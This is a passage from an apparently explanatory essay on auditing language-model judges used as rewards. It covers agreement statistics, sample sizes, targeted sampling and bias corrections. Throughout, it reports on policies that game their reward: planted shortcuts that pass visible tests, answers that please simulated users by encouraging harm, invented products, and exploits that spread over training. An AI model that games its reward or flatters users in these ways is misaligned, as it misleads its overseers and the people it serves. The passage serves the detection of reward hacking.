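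In another study, the averages matched well and the individual verdicts did not. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested ways of limiting a reward model's scores so that the policy has less to gain from extreme ones. To measure progress, they had GPT-5-nano choose between the policy's answer and a reference answer from the model that training started from. Two of the authors then made the same choice for 200 pairs drawn from all checkpoints of one run:

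| | Policy's win rate | Agreement with GPT-5-nano | Kappa with GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 70.0% | 75.5% | 0.451 |
| Second author | 71.5% | 75.0% | 0.451 |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% | | |

The first author and GPT-5-nano disagreed on 49 of the 200 pairs, but most of the disagreements cancelled out, so their win rates differed by only 1.5 points, or three wins. That is good enough for estimating how often the policy wins. It would not be enough for a reward, because training makes the outputs that benefit from errors more common, so the errors would stop cancelling out.

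The averages could match even if people and GPT-5-nano differed on how much the policy improved during training, because the 200 pairs were pooled across all checkpoints. For example, people might have preferred the policy in 70% of pairs in both halves of the run, while GPT-5-nano preferred it in 62% of pairs in the first half and 75% in the second. With equally many pairs from each half, the totals would be 70% and 68.5%, the same as in the comparison with the first author. GPT-5-nano's preference rate would then have shown a 13-point improvement that people did not see. Nothing suggests that this happened, but only separate figures for early and late checkpoints could rule it out.

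There are two further reasons not to treat this as a test for reward hacking. First, the reward came from a separate reward model, and GPT-5-nano only measured the results. Second, the authors rated pairs only from a run with their own method, in which the win rate kept improving. In the matching run without it, the reward model's score kept rising after about 10,000 steps while the win rate fell. People rated none of those outputs, so the study can't show whether GPT-5-nano still agreed with people once a policy had started to exploit the reward model.

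### Where the usual thresholds come from

The best-known scale for kappa comes from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). They called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. On this scale, GPT-5-nano's agreement with the two authors was moderate, and agreement for the judge of factual answers went from substantial to almost perfect. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis.

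Landis and Koch's example is more useful to an auditor than their labels. Two neurologists agreed on 43% of 149 patients from Winnipeg, for a kappa of about 0.2. One classified 56% of the patients as certain cases, and the other only 30%. Landis and Koch therefore tested separately whether the doctors used the categories equally often and whether they agreed on individual patients. An audit also needs to measure raters' leniency separately from their agreement on individual outputs, because the labels "moderate" and "substantial" describe only the agreement.

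The customary minimum values for alpha are 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. They come from content analysis, in which researchers study texts or images that people have sorted into categories, and are used to judge whether such data are reliable enough to analyse. They don't indicate how much error a reward can contain before a policy learns to exploit it.

Many researchers prefer to compare the judge's agreement with humans to the agreement among humans, which makes more sense than a fixed threshold because tasks differ so much. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, list the agreement between human annotators for ten datasets. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, 66% of the time on which of two chatbot conversations was better, and 33% of the time on which of 16 categories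 described the relation between two words. A fixed threshold of 80% would be easy to meet for the reviews and out of reach for the word relations. In the reward-shaping study, the two authors had a kappa of 0.527 with each other, so their 0.451 with GPT-5-nano looks better than it does in isolation.

A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, although people often call agreement between humans a ceiling. If two raters are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of yes-or-no verdicts, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%. A judge that agrees with each rater on 82% is about as accurate as one person. But while two people's mistakes may be scattered across many kinds of output, a judge may make the same mistake every time it sees a certain phrase, and a policy can learn to use that phrase.

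Calderon and colleagues turned the comparison with people into a formal test. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person is closer to the others' labels, with ties counting for both. The model is allowed to score somewhat lower than the person because it is so much cheaper. The suggested allowance is 20 percentage points when the people are experts, 15 for trained workers and 10 for crowd workers. Suppose the model does at least as well as an expert on 70% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 85%. The model needs to exceed 65%, so 70% is enough if the sample is large enough to make the difference statistically significant. The model passes the test if it wins this comparison against at least half of the people.

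The allowance strongly affects the result. The researchers varied it for four models, which passed on almost every dataset with values above 0.3 and failed on almost every one with values below 0.05. They say that any value can be valid if the user justifies it, for example by how serious mistakes would be. In an audit for reward hacking, there seems to be little reason to give the judge an allowance for being cheap. Its low cost explains why developers use it for training, but doesn't affect whether a measured gain is real.

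A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), no longer requires the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much the panel's agreement falls. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.9, the mixed panel's may drop to 0.89, and if the human panel has an alpha of 0.5, to 0.45. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed with a standard prompt and 95 with the best prompt for each model, so current models often fall short of this standard for replacing human raters.

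None of these limits was designed for outputs that a policy has optimized against the judge. Reinforcement learning selects for outputs that the judge tends to get wrong, whereas nobody selected the patients in Winnipeg for symptoms that one neurologist tended to misread. A judge that makes no false rejections and wrongly accepts 4 outputs in every 100 has a kappa of 0.92 when people accept half of them. The label for that kappa is "almost perfect", even if all four outputs use the same trick and the policy has only just discovered it. Policies have exploited judges with high static agreement, so meeting a threshold before training offers little protection.

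Running the tests again after training is better. Calderon and colleagues advise testing a model separately in every domain where it will serve as a judge, and a developer could treat each checkpoint as a separate domain. A judge that passed at the start and failed at the end would be suspect. But two passes would only mean that the judge remained, on average, an acceptable substitute for one rater. Its errors could still have shifted in the policy's favour without making it fail.

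### Deriving the threshold from the claimed gain

Alternatively, the developer can base the threshold on the claim they want to make. They can decide in advance how much of the gain in the judge's score may come from a change in the judge's errors. In the audit of factual answers, the score rose by 14 points and 6 of those came from such a change, so people confirmed 57% of the gain. That is enough to claim that most of the gain was real, but not that 80% was.

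The same level of agreement can be enough to support one claim but not another, which is the main argument for this approach. The judge's acceptance rate can't differ from people's by more than the share of outputs on which they disagree. With 95% agreement at both checkpoints, the score can therefore overstate the gain by at most 5 + 5 = 10 points. At least 20 points of a 30-point rise would then be real, but after a 2-point rise, agreement alone wouldn't show that the answers had improved at all. For the factual answers, the score could overstate the gain by up to 11 + 5 = 16 points, more than the score's entire rise, even though agreement of 89% and 95% sounds excellent. That figure falls to 6 only when the direction of the disagreements is taken into account, so audits should publish all four counts for each checkpoint.

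One objection to requiring that half of the gain be real is that hacking raises the score and so makes the tolerance larger. A policy with 8 points of real improvement may have up to 8 points of inflation, while a policy with 2 real points may have only 2. The objection is limited, because a gain that consists entirely of inflation always fails. The rule is still unsuitable for deciding whether training can safely continue, because a new exploit that accounts for one point out of 14 hardly affects the claim about past progress but may dominate the outputs a few hundred steps later.

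The approach also needs very large samples when gains are small, because the developer has to estimate a small difference between two differences. It requires people and the judge to use the same units, which is easy with yes-or-no verdicts but doubtful with grades. If a rater uses the low end of a scale more than the judge does, as *CogEvol* suggests its own did, three points from the rater may not mean the same as three points from the judge. The required share is a choice, like the bands for kappa. A developer could pick 50% after seeing that 57% of the gain was real, so developers have to record their choice before the ratings come in.

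Even so, a limit based on the gain is a better basis for claiming improvement than any conventional value of kappa or alpha, because it at least concerns the improvement itself. A second limit is needed on the false acceptance rate after training, and it should depend on how much harm a wrongly accepted output can do. Accepting one in twenty bad answers may be tolerable for a model that answers trivia questions, but it is not for one that recommends drug doses, however large the average gain.

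## What a random sample can and cannot rule out

A limit on the false acceptance rate is only useful if the audit is large enough to check it. The audit of short factual answers found no false acceptances but covered only 100 outputs from each stage. How much finding no false acceptances rules out depends on the sample's size, how the developer drew it and how reliably the raters grade.

### The chance of missing a rare exploit

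Suppose an exploit appears in a share p of a policy's outputs, and the developer draws n outputs at random. Each output has a chance of 1 − p of being free of the exploit, so all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

This table gives the chance of seeing none:

| Exploit's share of outputs | Sample of 36 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
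|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 3% | 33% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 70% | 37% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| *Upper bound if no case appears* | 8% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |

A sample of 100 contains one case of a 1% exploit on average, but more than a third of such samples contain none.

The last row works in the other direction, from a sample with no cases to a 95% upper bound on the true rate. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this bound in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The bound is the rate at which a sample of n would have a 5% chance of containing no cases, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For samples of more than about 30, this is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.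 At any rate above the bound, at least 95% of samples would contain a case, but this doesn't mean that the true rate is probably near 3/n.

Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless because a small trial found no harm, but even a tiny trial can rule out a large risk. Up to 31% of patients who receive a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%.

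Before testing a herd, veterinary authorities choose the lowest infection rate they want to be able to detect, called the design prevalence. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring of atypical scrapie*, which covers a disease of sheep and goats, uses a design prevalence of 10% as an example. If at least 10% of the animals are infected, the testing has a 95% chance of finding a case. If it finds none, up to 10% could still be infected. A developer who audits 100 outputs and finds no exploit should likewise report "at most 3%" instead of "none".

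A clean result can be strong evidence against a high exploit rate but only weak evidence against a lower one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how probable a clean result is under two possible rates. With 100 outputs, a clean result is nearly 14,000 times as probable at an exploit rate of 1% as at 10%. But it is only about 2.5 times as probable at 0.1% as at 1%, so a developer who was unsure between those two rates should remain fairly unsure.

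### What the audit of factual answers rules out

Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers after training. People rejected 36 of them, and the judge accepted none of those 36. By the formula above, the judge's false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 8%. If the rate had been 2%, the audit would have had roughly an even chance of finding no false acceptances. The judge accepted 59 answers, and people agreed with all of them, so up to about 5% of its acceptances could be wrong.

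The rise in agreement from 89% to 95% is weak evidence of a real change. If the two samples are independent, a difference at least this large would appear by chance in about 12% of audits even if agreement had not changed. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 1.5 percentage points to a rise of about 13.5. The researchers would have needed about 320 outputs from each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 89% to 95%.

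Every disagreement in this audit was a false rejection, so the same uncertainty applies to the six points of the judge's gain that people did not confirm. The 8-point gain that people measured has an interval from about −6 to 22 points. The estimate that 57% of the judge's gain was real is therefore very rough, and could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion in either direction.

The audit is still strong evidence that false acceptances did not produce most of the gain on Natural Questions. The judge accepted 21.4% of the Qwen policy's answers before training and 34.1% after, a gain of 12.7 points. If at most 5% of the acceptances after training are wrong, they account for at most 1.7 of those points, even if the judge made no such errors before training. An exploit that produced most of the gain would account for more than a sixth of the accepted answers, and a random sample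 of 59 acceptances would almost certainly have included at least one of those answers.

This argument assumes that the bound from the pooled sample holds for this policy and these questions. Only 25 of the audited answers after training came from this combination, and the judge would have accepted about nine of them at its usual rate. Even if raters found no errors in those nine, they could not by themselves rule out an error rate of 28%, which would account for almost 10 points.

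The result also depends on which error rate the developer assumes is the same across tasks. The calculation above uses the share of acceptances that are wrong. If the developer instead uses the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, the bound is 8% of a larger group, since about two thirds of this policy's answers are wrong. Wrong acceptances could then account for 5 to 6 points, which would still leave more than half of the gain.

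*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so a developer can't in general assume that rates measured on one system apply to another. Pooling seems reasonable here because, in all four combinations, the same judge compares answers of a few words with a known answer. Pooling would be much harder to defend in an audit that mixed poems with medical advice.

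### Why samples carry less information than their size suggests

All of these formulas treat each answer as an independent draw. But audits often sample several answers to each prompt, and answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an exploit appears in every answer to 5% of prompts and nowhere else. Sampling one answer to each of 100 prompts misses it 0.6% of the time, while sampling five answers to each of 20 prompts, which takes raters just as long to grade, misses it 36% of the time.

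Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between prompts. Dividing the sample size by D gives the number of independent answers that would be about as informative. If ρ is 0.5, five answers to each of 20 prompts are worth about 33 independent answers. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), confidence intervals widen by the square root of D, which in this example makes them about 1.7 times as wide. If all answers to a prompt always succeed or fail together, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes, each prompt counts as a single observation.

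The effect can be large even when ρ is small. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives the example of a survey on whether villagers still use donated stoves, with about 75 households per village and a ρ of 0.2. The design effect is 15.8, so visiting all 7,200 households in 96 villages gives about as much information as visiting 460 households chosen independently.

Language model failures seem to cluster by prompt. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), several models answered each prompt three times, and 14.4% of the answers were failures. If failures had been spread evenly, about 63% of prompt-model pairs would have had none. The actual figure was 81.7%, and several prompts produced failures in all three answers. One model failed much more often than the others, but that explains only a small part of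 the difference.

Kaur gives an example of how reports can obscure this. The published documentation for the language model Claude 2 says that the model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the documentation doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so they would want to know the share of responses that were harmful. An audit should report both the number of prompts and the number of outputs.

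Outputs from the same training run also share whatever that run learned. *hacktrace* (2026) reports ten runs that trained a policy to write code, with the same settings but different random seeds. Seven runs ended in hacking, where the policy passed the tests it could see but failed the full set. Two collapsed, and one remained honest but solved nothing. With one setting changed, seven of ten runs remained honest and two ended in hacking. The reward came from tests rather than a judge, but there is no obvious reason why runs against a judge should be more uniform. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns. One of their judges was exploited in only one of three runs, so an auditor who looked only at either of the other two would have cleared that judge.

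The number of training runs audited matters for claims about a training method, but not for claims about a single model. A developer who wants to know whether one finished model exploited its judge can audit that model and ignore other runs. A researcher who claims that a training method is safe from hacking is also making a claim about future runs, so the sample size is the number of runs audited. Yang and colleagues audited two policy families on two sets of questions, which amounts to four finished training runs. Even if all four were known to be free of hacking, the rate of hacking among similar runs could be as high as 53%.

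Errors by raters weaken a clean result further. If raters notice only half of the wrong answers that the judge accepts, the upper bound doubles, and the 5% for the factual answers becomes 10%. If they can't recognize a particular exploit at all, no sample is large enough. Raters also reject some good answers by mistake, which makes the judge appear to have wrongly accepted them. This hardly matters when real errors are common, but these mistakes can outnumber the real cases of a rare exploit. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in a thousand breaks the rules and a labeller wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless items, about half of the flagged items are mistakes. A developer who can't afford two ratings of every output should at least have a second rater check every apparent false acceptance, which costs little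 because there are usually few of them.

### Failures that averages can hide

An average can rise while the answers to some prompts get worse. If 95 answers improve by one point each and five lose four points each, the average rises by 0.75. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, looked for such cases in several small policies trained in different ways, comparing each policy's answers to the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints. Two language models acted as judges and rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. Abahana labelled a change as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while the first judge's rating fell.

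There were 1,920 such comparisons. Under the most aggressive training, which had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, 37 of 256 comparisons (14.5%) received the hacking label. In 3 of 12 settings, the averages at successive checkpoints never showed hacking, although individual prompts did. In one of these three settings, the evidence of hacking is a single label.

Some of the labelled changes look like real failures. Asked about tax software, one policy went from naming two real products to recommending "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose, but the two judges' ratings fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

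Most of the labels could nevertheless be noise. Each judge rated each answer only once, and Abahana counted almost any change above zero, so a chance drop from 7 to 6 in a rating was enough for a label if the reward also rose slightly. Under the aggressive training, both scores changed in 120 comparisons. The reward rose in 63 of them and the first judge's rating fell in 64. Both happened in 37 comparisons, and about 34 would be expected if the two changes were unrelated. When Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.2, the number of hacking labels across all settings dropped from 127 to 86, and none of the hacking labels based on averages remained.

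Abahana also reports that hacking was concentrated on particular prompts, citing the 38 of 64 prompts that received the label at least twice. But randomly assigning the 127 labels to the 64 prompts would also give about 38 prompts at least two. The study therefore gives little evidence of concentration, though other work suggests that failures often cluster.

The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and no people rated the answers. Abahana acknowledges both limits and says the prompt set is too small to estimate how often such failures occur in general use. The prompt-by-prompt comparison is still worth copying in a human audit, if the developer also counts the opposite cases, in which the reward falls and the rating rises. The 30 such cases under the aggressive training are a reasonable first estimate of how many of the 37 hacking labels noise alone would produce.

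### Widespread, rare and unsampled exploits

A random sample is good at ruling out a widespread exploit. One hundred independent outputs are enough to detect an exploit that affects 3% of outputs, if raters can recognize it. An exploit that greatly raises the judge's score usually has to be much more common than that. The audit by Yang and colleagues supports a claim of this kind.

Ruling out a rare exploit takes far more work. Kaur calculates that it takes 299 independent trials with no exploits to rule out a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. Comparing two rates is harder still. A tester needs about 3,700 trials of each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a 1% rate has halved. In an audit, detecting that the judge's false acceptance rate has risen from 5% to 10% takes about 430 bad answers from each stage, or 860 outputs per stage if half are bad.

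Whether this is practical depends on the task. The students in *Flaw or Artifact?* needed six seconds per answer, and at that rate one person could check 3,000 short factual answers in five hours. An audit like the one by Yang and colleagues could therefore have been many times larger with little extra work. A long medical reply might plausibly take ten minutes to check, so 3,000 of them would take 500 hours, or 1,000 if two raters checked each one.

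An exploit that is rare early in training can later take over. In the main experiments by Lyu and colleagues, one pattern did so even though wrongly rewarded answers of that kind made up only about 0.75% of each training step at the start. A random sample of 100 answers from the starting policy would miss a pattern that common 47% of the time. In three other runs, a pattern that began at between 0.35% and 0.57% of answers had replaced the first exploit by step 300. A clean sample from an early checkpoint is therefore a poor reason to stop checking, since a later audit would easily catch these patterns once they fill much of the output.

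A random sample can't support a claim that an exploit is absent from prompts outside the population sampled. Kaur describes a hypothetical model that fails on exactly the prompts that users often send but testers never draw. No number of clean tests would reveal those failures. In practice, test prompts can differ widely from what users send. Kaur found that prompts in two well-known safety tests resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled real users' questions. Those questions came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests represent deliberate attacks.

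The same problem affects audits of judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 directories of code. On the full set of 54 repositories, agreement fell to 51.9%. Part of the drop probably came from tuning the judge to the small set, which is a good reason never to audit a judge on the examples used to improve it.

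A random sample of all prompts can also leave an important group almost untested. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems. If hard problems make up a tenth of the prompts, a sample of 100 contains about ten of them, and ten clean answers cannot rule out an exploit in 26% of answers to hard problems. A developer who cares about hard problems needs a separate bound for them, which requires rating many more of those answers than a simple random sample would provide.

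## Choosing which outputs to rate and correcting the judge's average

A developer who can pay for 200 ratings can find more failures to study by choosing outputs that are more likely to contain an exploit, instead of taking a simple random sample. The share of failures in the chosen outputs doesn't show how common failures are overall, but the developer can still estimate that if they know each output's chance of selection. They can also use a few hundred ratings to correct the judge's average over thousands of outputs that nobody has read.

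### Where to look for exploits

An exploit raises the score, so the highest-scoring outputs are an obvious place to start. Eshuijs and colleagues, whose policies learned to please simulated users, looked at each policy's ten highest-rewarded answers to therapy users who wanted encouragement. Some policies got their rewards by encouraging harm, while the larger ones got high rewards with much less of it. A high score is therefore a reason to read an output, but it doesn't show that the output is bad. Reading only the top scores also misses an exploit that lifts a bad answer from 2 to 5 when good answers get an 8. If the judge only accepts or rejects outputs, there are no top scores, but the auditor can skip the rejected outputs when looking for false acceptances.

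Comparing the judge's scores on the same prompt before and after training would catch a prompt whose score went from 2 to 5. But the scores are noisy, so over thousands of prompts, many of the largest gains will come from the judge happening to score the old answer too low and the new one too high. Having the judge grade both answers several more times removes most of these cases. The comparison still won't single out an exploit that adds half a point to every answer, such as a flattering opening.

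Late checkpoints are worth oversampling because some exploits take time to develop. In the same study, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 language model became no more harmful in the first half of training, but its harm score then rose sharply and passed those of the two smallest models in its family. However, late outputs alone don't show when an exploit began, and they may not include an early exploit that another has since replaced.

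An ordinary program can flag unusual length or format at almost no cost. To find other features to count, Eshuijs and colleagues read the answers whose reward differed most from their harm score. For users asking for advice, the harm score alone explained 29% of the variation in reward, and adding features such as warnings, questions and referrals to a professional raised this to 48%. In the therapy setting, adding such features raised it from 5% to 24%.

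These counts still need interpretation. The researchers expected words like "however" to lower the reward on political questions, because the simulated users wanted agreement, but such words raised it. Many answers presented the opposing view first and then explained why the user was right. A program also finds only the features someone thought to count, so it would miss a false claim in an answer of normal length and style.

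Developers can also have a second judge grade the outputs, then read the ones on which the two judges disagree. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents small machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the visible test score but failed on hidden data. Two language models then judged whether each of 1,258 runs was reward hacking, though their verdicts were not used as a reward. The judges disagreed on 81 runs, and 57 of these came from one of the three tasks, where they had different thresholds for dismissing a gain as noise. Disagreements can therefore come from unclear definitions as easily as from exploits.

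Reading only the disputed runs also misses errors that the judges share. People labelled 31 of the runs without seeing the judges' verdicts, concentrating on difficult and disputed cases. After the researchers removed unclear cases, 25 remained, and each judge matched the human label on 19. The two judges agreed on 23 of the 25, but in five of those both contradicted the human label. Reading only the disputed runs would have found two of the seven that at least one judge apparently got wrong.

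Prasad and colleagues warn that this sample gives no unbiased estimate of the judges' accuracy. The judges were wrong in 5 of the 23 cases, or 22%. Applying that rate to the 1,177 runs on which the judges agreed would give about 256 wrong verdicts. The real number is probably much lower, because people had looked for hard cases. Nobody can calculate that number from these labels without knowing how likely each run was to be chosen.

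### Turning a targeted sample into a rate

If the developer draws outputs at random but with unequal chances, weighting corrects the distortion. Each rated output counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ (y / π)

Here N is the number of outputs the developer could have drawn, and the sum is over the rated outputs. For each one, y is 1 if raters find an exploit and 0 otherwise, and π is the output's chance of selection. An output with a 10% chance of selection counts as ten outputs.

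Suppose a trained policy has written 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are unusually long. The developer divides them into two groups, or strata, and draws 100 answers at random from each:

| | Answers | Rated | Exploits found | Each rated answer stands for | Estimated exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually long | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| All others | 9,000 | 100 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 21 | | 290 |

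The raw share of exploits is 21 in 200, or 10.5%, but the weighted estimate is 2.9%. A simple random sample of 200 would have contained about six exploits, so targeting gave the developer more than three times as many examples to study. Targeting hardly improved the estimate of the rate, however. The standard error is about 1.0 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for a simple random sample.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the ordinary answers. The single exploit found among them contributes almost a third of the estimate. Without it the estimate would be 2.0%, and with one more it would be 3.8%. Even if raters had found none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3%, or 270 of the 9,000 ordinary answers. A developer who rates only the long answers can't use weighting to account for exploits in the others, because those had no chance of selection.

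Eshuijs and colleagues oversampled late answers when they audited their harm judge. For most of the sample, they drew four answers per policy in each setting, and answers written after step 210 of 300 were three times as likely to be chosen. If every step supplied equally many answers, about 56% of the sample came from the last 30% of training. To estimate an average for the whole run, each earlier answer would have to count three times as much as each later one. The researchers describe no such weighting, so their averages give extra weight to late training. That suits an audit for harm that develops late, and the blinding kept the three raters from expecting late answers to be worse.

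Another sampling choice matters more for their conclusions. All but 8 of the 150 answers went to users who wanted encouragement or agreement, and those 8 were included because of a programming error. The study's main measure is the difference in harm between answers to these users and answers to everyone else. The researchers argue that the judge's leniency cancels out in that difference, but this is true only if the judge is equally lenient towards both kinds of answer. Eight answers are too few to test that.

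### Correcting the average with human ratings

A judge can score every output, but averaging more scores makes the estimate more precise without removing its bias. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calculated 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores in 50 repetitions of an experiment, and none contained the true value (*Causal Judge Evaluation*).

The *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in 1978, estimates how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that judge other models. The correction starts from the formula for the judge's acceptance rate given earlier and solves it for q, the share of outputs that people would accept:

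q = (judge's acceptance rate − FA) / (1 − FR − FA)

FA and FR are the false acceptance and false rejection rates, which the developer estimates from outputs that people have rated.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs taken from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On pairs with known answers, a language model missed 9 of 70 similar pairs (FR = 12.9%) and wrongly marked 3 of 94 others as similar (FA = 3.2%). If the model marked 10% of all pairs as similar, the corrected share would be (10 − 3.2) / (100 − 12.9 − 3.2), or 8.1%.

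The correction's denominator is one minus the sum of the two error rates, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad outputs equally often. When J is small, the correction magnifies errors in its inputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a J of 0.094 for one judge grading one model's answers to biology questions. At that value, a one-point error in the acceptance rate moves the corrected figure by more than ten points.

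Too few labels can also make the result meaningless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the error rates for a set of film recommendations was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected values fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. The correction could not recover any of them because it can only rescale what the judge flags.

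*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the judge's bias directly and needs no error rates. In the setting described by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, its formula is

estimate = judge's average on unrated outputs + average of (people's verdict − judge's verdict) on rated outputs

The audit of short factual answers by Yang and colleagues has the numbers needed for both methods. Prediction-powered inference adds the 11 and 5 false rejections per 100 answers to the judge's acceptance rates on the full test sets, which gives 41 + 11 = 52% before training and 53 + 5 = 58% after:

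| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, full test sets | 41% | 53% | 12 points |
| People, 100 answers per stage | 56% | 64% | 8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 52% | 58% | 6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from each stage | 51% | 57% | 6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from before training only | 51% | 66% | 15 points |

According to both corrections, about half of the gain the judge measured was real. Combining the human ratings with the judge's verdicts also makes the estimate more precise. With human ratings alone, the interval for the gain runs from about −6 to 22 points. Prediction-powered inference narrows it to about −1.5 to 13.5 points, which still includes zero.

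Prediction-powered inference can be less precise than using people's ratings alone if the judge is poor. Dorner and colleagues describe a later version that avoids this by reducing the weight on the judge's scores when they correlate weakly with people's verdicts. Both versions assume that people rated a simple random sample. If the developer used strata, the developer should apply the same inverse weighting as before to each difference between people and the judge.

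### Why the ratings must come from the trained policy

In the last row of the table, the developer measures the judge's error rates once, before training, and keeps using them. The judge wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers before training but only 8% after. Applying the old rate to the new score therefore adds credit for correct answers that the judge already accepted. The "corrected" gain is 15 points, which is probably further from the truth than the raw gain of 12.

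Reward hacking makes the mistake worse. In the invented case where training did not improve the answers, people accept 50% of them both before and after training. But correcting the judge's final acceptance rate of 60% with error rates from before training gives 71%. The developer sees a gain of 21 points when the true gain is zero, and may trust the corrected figure more than the raw score because the correction has supposedly removed the judge's bias.

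Error rates measured on one set of outputs apply to another when the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. The correction then remains valid even if the share of correct answers changes. An exploit breaks this condition because the judge accepts a wrong answer that contains the trick and rejects an equally wrong one without it.

Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can differ even between two models that nobody had trained against it. The biology judge's J was 0.094 on answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.382 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In simulations with a weak judge, sharing error rates between two models could make the comparison more biased than using the raw scores.

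A partial remedy is to estimate error rates separately for different kinds of output, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for. This would help with a known exploit that a program can sort into its own stratum, but not with an unknown one.

Landesberg and Narayan tested whether a correction to a judge's scores still holds when the policy changes. They had five policies answer 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. A cheap judge scored the answers, and GPT-5 graded them in place of people. The researchers used one policy's answers to fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into GPT-5's grades. For each of the other four policies, they tested whether the average difference between GPT-5's grades and the converted scores was zero.

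Three policies passed: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different prompt, and a larger model from the same family. The fourth, which was instructed to give poor, confusing answers, clearly failed, as the converted scores overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 0.065, a smaller but statistically significant bias.

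None of these policies had learned from the judge's scores, so the three passes don't show that a correction would still work after reinforcement learning. But the test is well suited to an audit. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each policy, and a developer could run the test on each checkpoint with that many labels.

A judge can pass a check with so few labels and still be considerably biased. If people and the judge disagree on a tenth of outputs, 200 labels give about an 80% chance of detecting a six-point bias but would usually miss a three-point one. A judge could also pass because its errors cancel out, for example if it overrates exploits among the top scores and underrates plain answers lower down. The researchers therefore suggest also checking each tenth of the score range separately.

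Training can change two other things that a fitted curve relies on. It may push scores above any in the labelled sample, where the curve is flat and no data support it. Landesberg and Narayan advise against reporting a policy's quality in that case until outputs in the new range have been labelled. Training is also meant to change the share of good outputs. In an experiment on pairs of answers, the first answer was better in 51% of the test pairs but only 30% of the labelled ones, and the curve's estimate was off by 0.14. The Rogan–Gladen correction had almost no bias when the shares differed in this way, but when they matched, the curve was much more precise.

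These are reasons to have people rate new outputs at every checkpoint the developer wants to make a claim about. If a correction fails the test, the developer can still use the same labels to estimate the bias again.

### How many ratings a judge can save

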